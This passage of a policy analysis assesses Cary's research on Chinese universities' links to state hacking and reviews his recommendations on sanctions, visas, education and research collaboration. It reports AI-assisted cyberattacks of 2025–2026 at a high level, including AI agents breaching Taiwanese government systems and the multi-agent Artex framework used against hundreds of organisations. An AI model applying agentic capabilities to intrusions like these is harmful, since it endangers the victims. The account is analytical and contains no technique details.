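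Lee describes two cases involving Taiwan. In July 2026 attackers used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 government systems, break into at least 85 accounts and steal more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream investigated but could not tell which AI model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit. In the second case, which has a firmer link to China, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to the Chinese model DeepSeek and other open models.

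That autumn, China-linked groups began using Artex, a framework that coordinates several AI agents to probe networks. According to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike found one group, Vapor Panda, using it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries from 17 October. At least nine break-ins were confirmed, and humans coordinated the intrusions. Arghire's *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (2026) describes a campaign on a similar scale by a group called Storm-0940. The two accounts may overlap, since security firms often give the same hackers different names.

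In December US officials told the *New York Times* that they suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex to breach several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Beijing routinely denies such allegations, as AsiaOne notes in *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

### Whether any of it came from a university

None of these findings points to a technique from one of Cary's six universities. The attackers' tools that investigators could identify were commercial or downloadable models, open-source frameworks and Artex. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found more than 1,400 exposed copies of Artex. Its original author may have withdrawn it, but Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were distributing it to anyone.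 An academic origin is possible, but a hacking group that can download a tool does not need a university partnership to get it.

The absence of visible AI use in attacks is weak evidence against transfer, just as Harbin's missing papers are weak evidence of secret work. Staffan Truvé of Recorded Future told The Record in 2021 that investigators would find it nearly impossible to distinguish an AI-based algorithm from a normal one, unless the speed or volume of activity gave it away. Speed has given some attackers away. Google said that fully automated AI tools left noisy traces, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). But a university's tool for finding software flaws would run before an attack began, so the victim would see only the resulting exploit.

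The public evidence is also lopsided because Anthropic and Google can monitor their own models for misuse and publish what they find, while the companies behind Chinese models, as Lee points out, do not report such incidents. Hackers who use a Chinese model, or a private tool from a university laboratory, are therefore less likely to appear in public reports.

### The forecast of modest change

In 2021, CSET forecast that AI would not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace, which was reasonable given the technology at the time. Musser and Garriott, also at CSET, expected "incremental" gains for defenders and no clear advantage for either side, barring major breakthroughs. The system that won DARPA's 2016 contest later lost to all 14 human teams in an ordinary hacking competition. AI agents that could plan an attack or a defence had worked mostly in very simplified simulations of a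 network.

The breakthroughs have come, and any forecast of small changes to the daily practice of hacking has clearly failed. SecurityBrief Asia still described the overall change as incremental, but it reported a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Two months after its September report, Google titled its next one "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". According to CSET's *CyberAI* page, CSET's Andrew Lohn now argues that AI-assisted hacking is breaking down core defences.

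The narrower claim about competition between states has held up better, though "almost certainly" was too confident. Vapor Panda had nine confirmed break-ins among more than 200 targets. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), specialists at CrowdStrike and another security firm, GitGuardian, said that Artex exploits the same kinds of flaws that hackers have used for years, only faster. Defenders also have AI that finds and fixes flaws. But if officials are right about the CIA and FBI networks, exploiting familiar flaws faster can be enough to do serious damage.

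The six universities' papers were a poor guide to the tools Chinese operations would use in 2026. Most described specialised detectors trained for a single task, while the attackers of 2026 rely on general-purpose models that can write code and plan several steps ahead. The Xidian professors' view that AI was best suited to finding flaws has held up well, though.

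## What Cary recommended and how policymakers used the work

*Academics, AI, and APTs* is meant to help analysts anticipate Chinese operations, and CSET's summary of it contains no policy recommendations. Cary made recommendations eleven months later, in February 2022, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked him what Congress should do. He wanted the United States to consider adding some universities, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong and Southeast, to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. He also proposed visas for the relatives of people immigrating from China, and more cybersecurity education for Americans.

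### What a listing could achieve

On sanctions, Cary seems at first to contradict himself. He testified that sanctioning universities for past hacking "might feel like a worthwhile policy initiative, but I contend it is not", yet he also suggested listing two of them. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Most hackers need only a computer, an internet connection and training.
2. Export controls can't keep those things from a Chinese university, so they won't slow China's hacking.
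3. Advanced research in other fields often requires advanced tools.
4. A listing can therefore set back a university's other departments, even if its hackers carry on as before.

Cary therefore rejects a listing as a remedy for hacking but supports it for its effects elsewhere. This is consistent, but it is a rather weak justification for a listing. Weapons research in a university's materials laboratory is a reason to list the university whatever its cybersecurity school does. But if the laboratory does ordinary science, a listing punishes it for the conduct of colleagues in another department, which Cary himself says won't change. He mentions only possible "knock-on effects in other areas of research", without saying which areas.

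Putting a university on the Entity List can have broad effects. The Commerce Department added the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, before Cary's report came out, in a group of organisations that it accused of helping to buy American goods for the Chinese military. The American company MathWorks then cut off the university's access to MATLAB, a program that engineers and students in many fields use for calculation and simulation.

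Cary's suggestion implies that Shanghai Jiao Tong and Southeast were not on the list in February 2022. The Commerce Department amends the list several times a year, so readers can check the current version for those two universities and for Hainan, Xidian and Zhejiang. McFaul and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority of the research institutions in their data on PLA contracts faced no US sanctions.

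Cary also expected a listing to stop other departments from drawing on American talent through joint research. This is somewhat overstated. A listing restricts exports, including controlled technical information, but US export rules generally don't cover research intended for open publication, so two professors could still write a paper together. Many American universities would probably avoid a listed partner anyway, so Cary may be right about the effect even though the law doesn't require it.

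### Whether hackers now need more than a laptop

The first step of the argument was sound in 2022. According to *Tipping the Scales*, most automated hacking tools have historically needed little computing power, but the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot. A hacking group may now want advanced chips or access to a leading model, as well as a trained operator, so export controls might seem to offer a way to limit what such groups can do.

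Listing a university would not have stopped the hackers in the Chinese operations of 2025 and 2026 from using AI. They used a commercial American service, downloaded open models and, in one case, ran a model on their victims' own cloud systems.

Chips matter more for training models, but companies such as DeepSeek do most of that work, and listing Southeast University would not affect them. A listing could make it harder for a university laboratory to get the many advanced chips it would need to train its own large model to find software flaws. But it might add little, because in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to all of China. A listing would matter more if Washington relaxed that rule.

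Hackers now need access to a capable AI model as well as a computer, an internet connection and training. Because they can easily get a model, Cary's conclusion about universities still holds.

### Visas and education

Cary based his visa proposal on a video from late 2021. A Chinese woman in Australia answered a call from her father's phone and found a police officer on the other end, with her father in the officer's office. The officer questioned her about a Twitter account and asked when her visa would expire. Cary thought similar pressure could make researchers abroad cooperate with Chinese intelligence. If their families could move to the United States too, the state would have much less leverage over the researchers.

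This recommendation treats a Chinese researcher as a possible victim of coercion, and it would let the United States keep the talent while reducing the risk. It would only partly work, since some relatives would not want to leave and Beijing might not let others go. It also conflicts with the May 2020 US proclamation on military-civil fusion, which would presumably bar some of the graduates Cary hoped to attract.

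Cary wanted Congress to focus its education efforts on high schools. According to CSET's preliminary figures, just over 1 percent of American high school students were taking Advanced Placement computer science, a college-level course. The share of high schools offering any computer science had risen from 35 percent in 2018 to over 50 percent in 2021. Cary noted that China had modelled its cybersecurity degrees on American standards and had held more than a dozen rounds of automated hacking contests, while the United States had held none since 2016. DARPA has since run the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025.

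China also had a shortage, which the commission put at about 1.4 million cybersecurity professionals. It quoted a Chinese official who said in 2018 that the country produced only around 8,000 cybersecurity graduates a year. Cary's emphasis on training makes sense if skilled people are the scarce resource in hacking, which his argument about sanctions also assumes. AI agents that do more of the work would weaken the case for training large numbers of operators, though people would still have to direct the agents and repair what they break.

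### Why keep working with Chinese researchers

Cary told the commission that the United States might gain more than China from joint research on cyber defence. A new technique for identifying malware helps everyone who adopts it, and a researcher who reports a flaw responsibly helps protect every user of the program. He singled out Zhejiang University, which attracts leading cryptographers, and said the United States should welcome its graduates.

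Cary's evidence comes from an American bug-bounty platform, which pays people for reporting flaws. The platform gave him its 2021 figures privately and asked him not to name it.

| Country of researcher | Paid in 2021 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.7 million | 15% |
| China | $4.2 million | 10% |
| India | $4.1 million | 9% |
| Russia | $2.0 million | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $2.0 million | 5% |

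Companies spent $44 million on the platform that year, and 85 percent of it went to researchers outside the United States. Cary cautions that the loss from excluding Chinese researchers could be smaller than the payments suggest, because somebody else might have found some of the same flaws a little later. But a flaw can also do far more damage than the bounty a company pays for it.

The table is good evidence that American companies benefit from Chinese security researchers. It is weaker evidence about universities, because a bounty hunter reports a discovery to the company that can fix it, whereas a joint research project may teach both sides a method. The figures also mostly predate China's 48-hour reporting rule, which took effect late in the year they cover. The commission notes that the rule also forbids researchers from sharing flaws with anyone overseas except an affected vendor.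 A bounty platform is an intermediary, so some Chinese researchers may have decided that using one was no longer worth the risk.

Joint academic papers are a closer test of Cary's argument. *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023), the MERICS study of European-Chinese collaboration, gives nine examples of papers written with Chinese cybersecurity schools or APT-linked institutions. Six are about detecting attacks or abnormal behaviour, including one by Xidian and a French university on protecting internet-connected devices. These six fit his description of research that helps everybody.

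A seventh case doesn't fit Cary's comparison of attack and defence as well. Researchers at a Finnish university worked with the PLA's Information Engineering University on identifying encrypted traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs). A company might use the technique to police its own network, but a government could use it to find citizens who are evading censorship, which would do harm without helping anyone hack a foreign target.

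### What the commission took from Cary

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission relied on Cary throughout the cyber chapter of its 2022 report to Congress. It cited his testimony on vulnerability reporting, cybersecurity degrees and hacking contests, and cited the 2021 CSET report when stating that Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of Information Security Engineering is on a PLA base.

Cary's work mattered most in the commission's passage on "a pipeline for offensive research" between universities and the Strategic Support Force. Cary used "clear and direct" pipeline only for joint laboratories with the PLA, but the commission applied the phrase to a wider set of examples that also included research grants and Shanghai Jiao Tong's programme for testing defences against APTs. It repeated without question his reading of that programme as a "bold admission".

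The commission also left out Cary's qualification that most Chinese universities probably did little more than train students. It instead placed his examples alongside at least 60 universities under the ministry and agency that oversee the defence industry, and said many of them produce knowledge the PLA can use even without formal collaboration. That may be true, but it would be true of any university that publishes its research.

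The chapter then recommends that Congress direct the Treasury to ban investment in and other financial transactions with Chinese entities involved in state-sponsored hacking of American targets. It would cover universities that "have been affiliated with" state-sponsored APT groups or have served as contractors for the MSS or the PLA.

Cary had asked Congress to consider export restrictions on some universities and named two. The commission's version is much broader and doesn't define affiliation. A loose reading could cover Zhejiang, whose only claimed tie to APT1 is that the group recruited its graduates. The clause on contractors could apply to a university that had only sold the PLA translation software. American universities might then be unable to pay their share of a joint project, and a company might hesitate to pay a bounty to a professor at one of these institutions. Such a ban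 would reduce the collaboration that Cary had defended in the same hearing.

A financial ban would also be unlikely to achieve much against universities. It could hurt a hacking contractor that wants foreign investors, but a Chinese public university gets most of its money at home. The commission used Cary's evidence of universities' ties to state hacking, but its passage on universities does not address his doubts about sanctions, and none of the chapter's four recommendations take up his proposals on visas or American schools.

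### The wider argument about research security

Arcesati and colleagues also cite Cary's 2021 report as a source on Chinese cybersecurity schools and their links to hacking campaigns. Their data show why it is difficult to act on such links. They collected 36,951 AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 with authors in both China and Europe, but usually could not tell which division of a Chinese university an author belonged to. A university with a military laboratory may also have hundreds of researchers who have no involvement with it.

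Some of the joint work had little to do with hacking. The European Union supported one project on electric motor drives, whose partners included Zhejiang and Harbin, and another on low-carbon chemical production that involved Southeast. A blanket restriction would affect the "other departments" that do this kind of work.

The American debate since then has mostly concerned military technology. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published reports in 2024 and 2025 criticising federally funded research with Chinese institutions tied to the military, and members of the House proposed withholding federal money from researchers who take part in it. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) examines research institutes affiliated with the PLA and describes international collaboration as one way China pursues its technological goals. ISDP (2026) looked at American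 institutions' work with Chinese defence laboratories. These publications share Cary's general concern, but a joint paper on materials or missiles has little bearing on his claims about hacking.

Strider also recounts an investigation at Stanford University that found Chinese intelligence operatives had posed as students to target researchers. Cary had argued that working with a Chinese university does not make an American university more likely to be spied on, because Beijing decides what it wants and then goes after whoever has it. The Stanford case is compatible with that argument, but it suggests that approaching researchers personally can work where hacking might fail, and a joint project gives more people a reason to approach them.

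Defenders of openness accept that some theft occurs. The National Academies' *The Evolution of the Government–University Research Partnership* (2020) reports that one speaker wanted universities to be "super vigilant" where espionage was a threat. It also reports the argument that science is not a zero-sum game and that the United States benefits from good research by foreigners, whether they do it in America or abroad. In later CSET work, McFaul and colleagues similarly want policy to impede the PLA while allowing harmless and useful collaborations to continue.

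Broad suspicion also harms individuals. Six days after Cary testified, the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme begun in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and related offences. Critics had complained that the initiative cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent, and the department accepted that it had helped create a perception of bias. Lists of universities can also cast suspicion on researchers. Nearly all the AI papers CSET found at Harbin were about medicine, but the people who wrote them would still have to name the university in visa interviews and job applications.

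### MI5's warning

The official warning closest to Cary's subject came from Britain's domestic security agency, MI5, which issued an alert about the China General Technology Research Institute on 30 September 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* that MI5 found the institute's main purpose was to fund research that improves the technical capability of the MSS. More than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to its projects, though some may not have known who was paying. The projects' subjects included AI, cybersecurity and steganography, the hiding of messages inside other data. China rejected the accusation, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*.

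Muncaster does not mention Cary, and the alert concerns a funding body, not one of the six universities Cary studied. But the alert exposes a gap in Cary's case for collaboration. He had considered whether a partnership would make an American university a bigger target for spies, while MI5 worried that the academics' own work was making the spies better at their jobs, which can happen even if nobody steals anything. Cary would presumably answer that defensive research helps both sides. That argument is harder to defend for covert communications, another subject on MI5's list, when an intelligence service has chosen the project and is paying for it.

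MI5 told universities to trace the funding of any research they do with Chinese institutions, and reminded them that assisting a foreign intelligence service is a crime. Tracing funding is a better test than a list of universities because it can distinguish an MSS project from an unrelated one at the same university. But it takes more work, and a funder may be able to hide its involvement.

The alert followed a briefing earlier in the year for the leaders of more than 70 universities. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* reports that the head of MI5 and the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre warned them that Chinese agents were using LinkedIn and offers of money to recruit staff and students.

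In November 2025, the British government announced a policy of promoting scientific cooperation with China in four areas, according to RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*: climate and environment, planetary science and astronomy, health, and agriculture. These areas do not include AI or cybersecurity, so the policy does not encourage the defensive research that Cary most wanted to protect.
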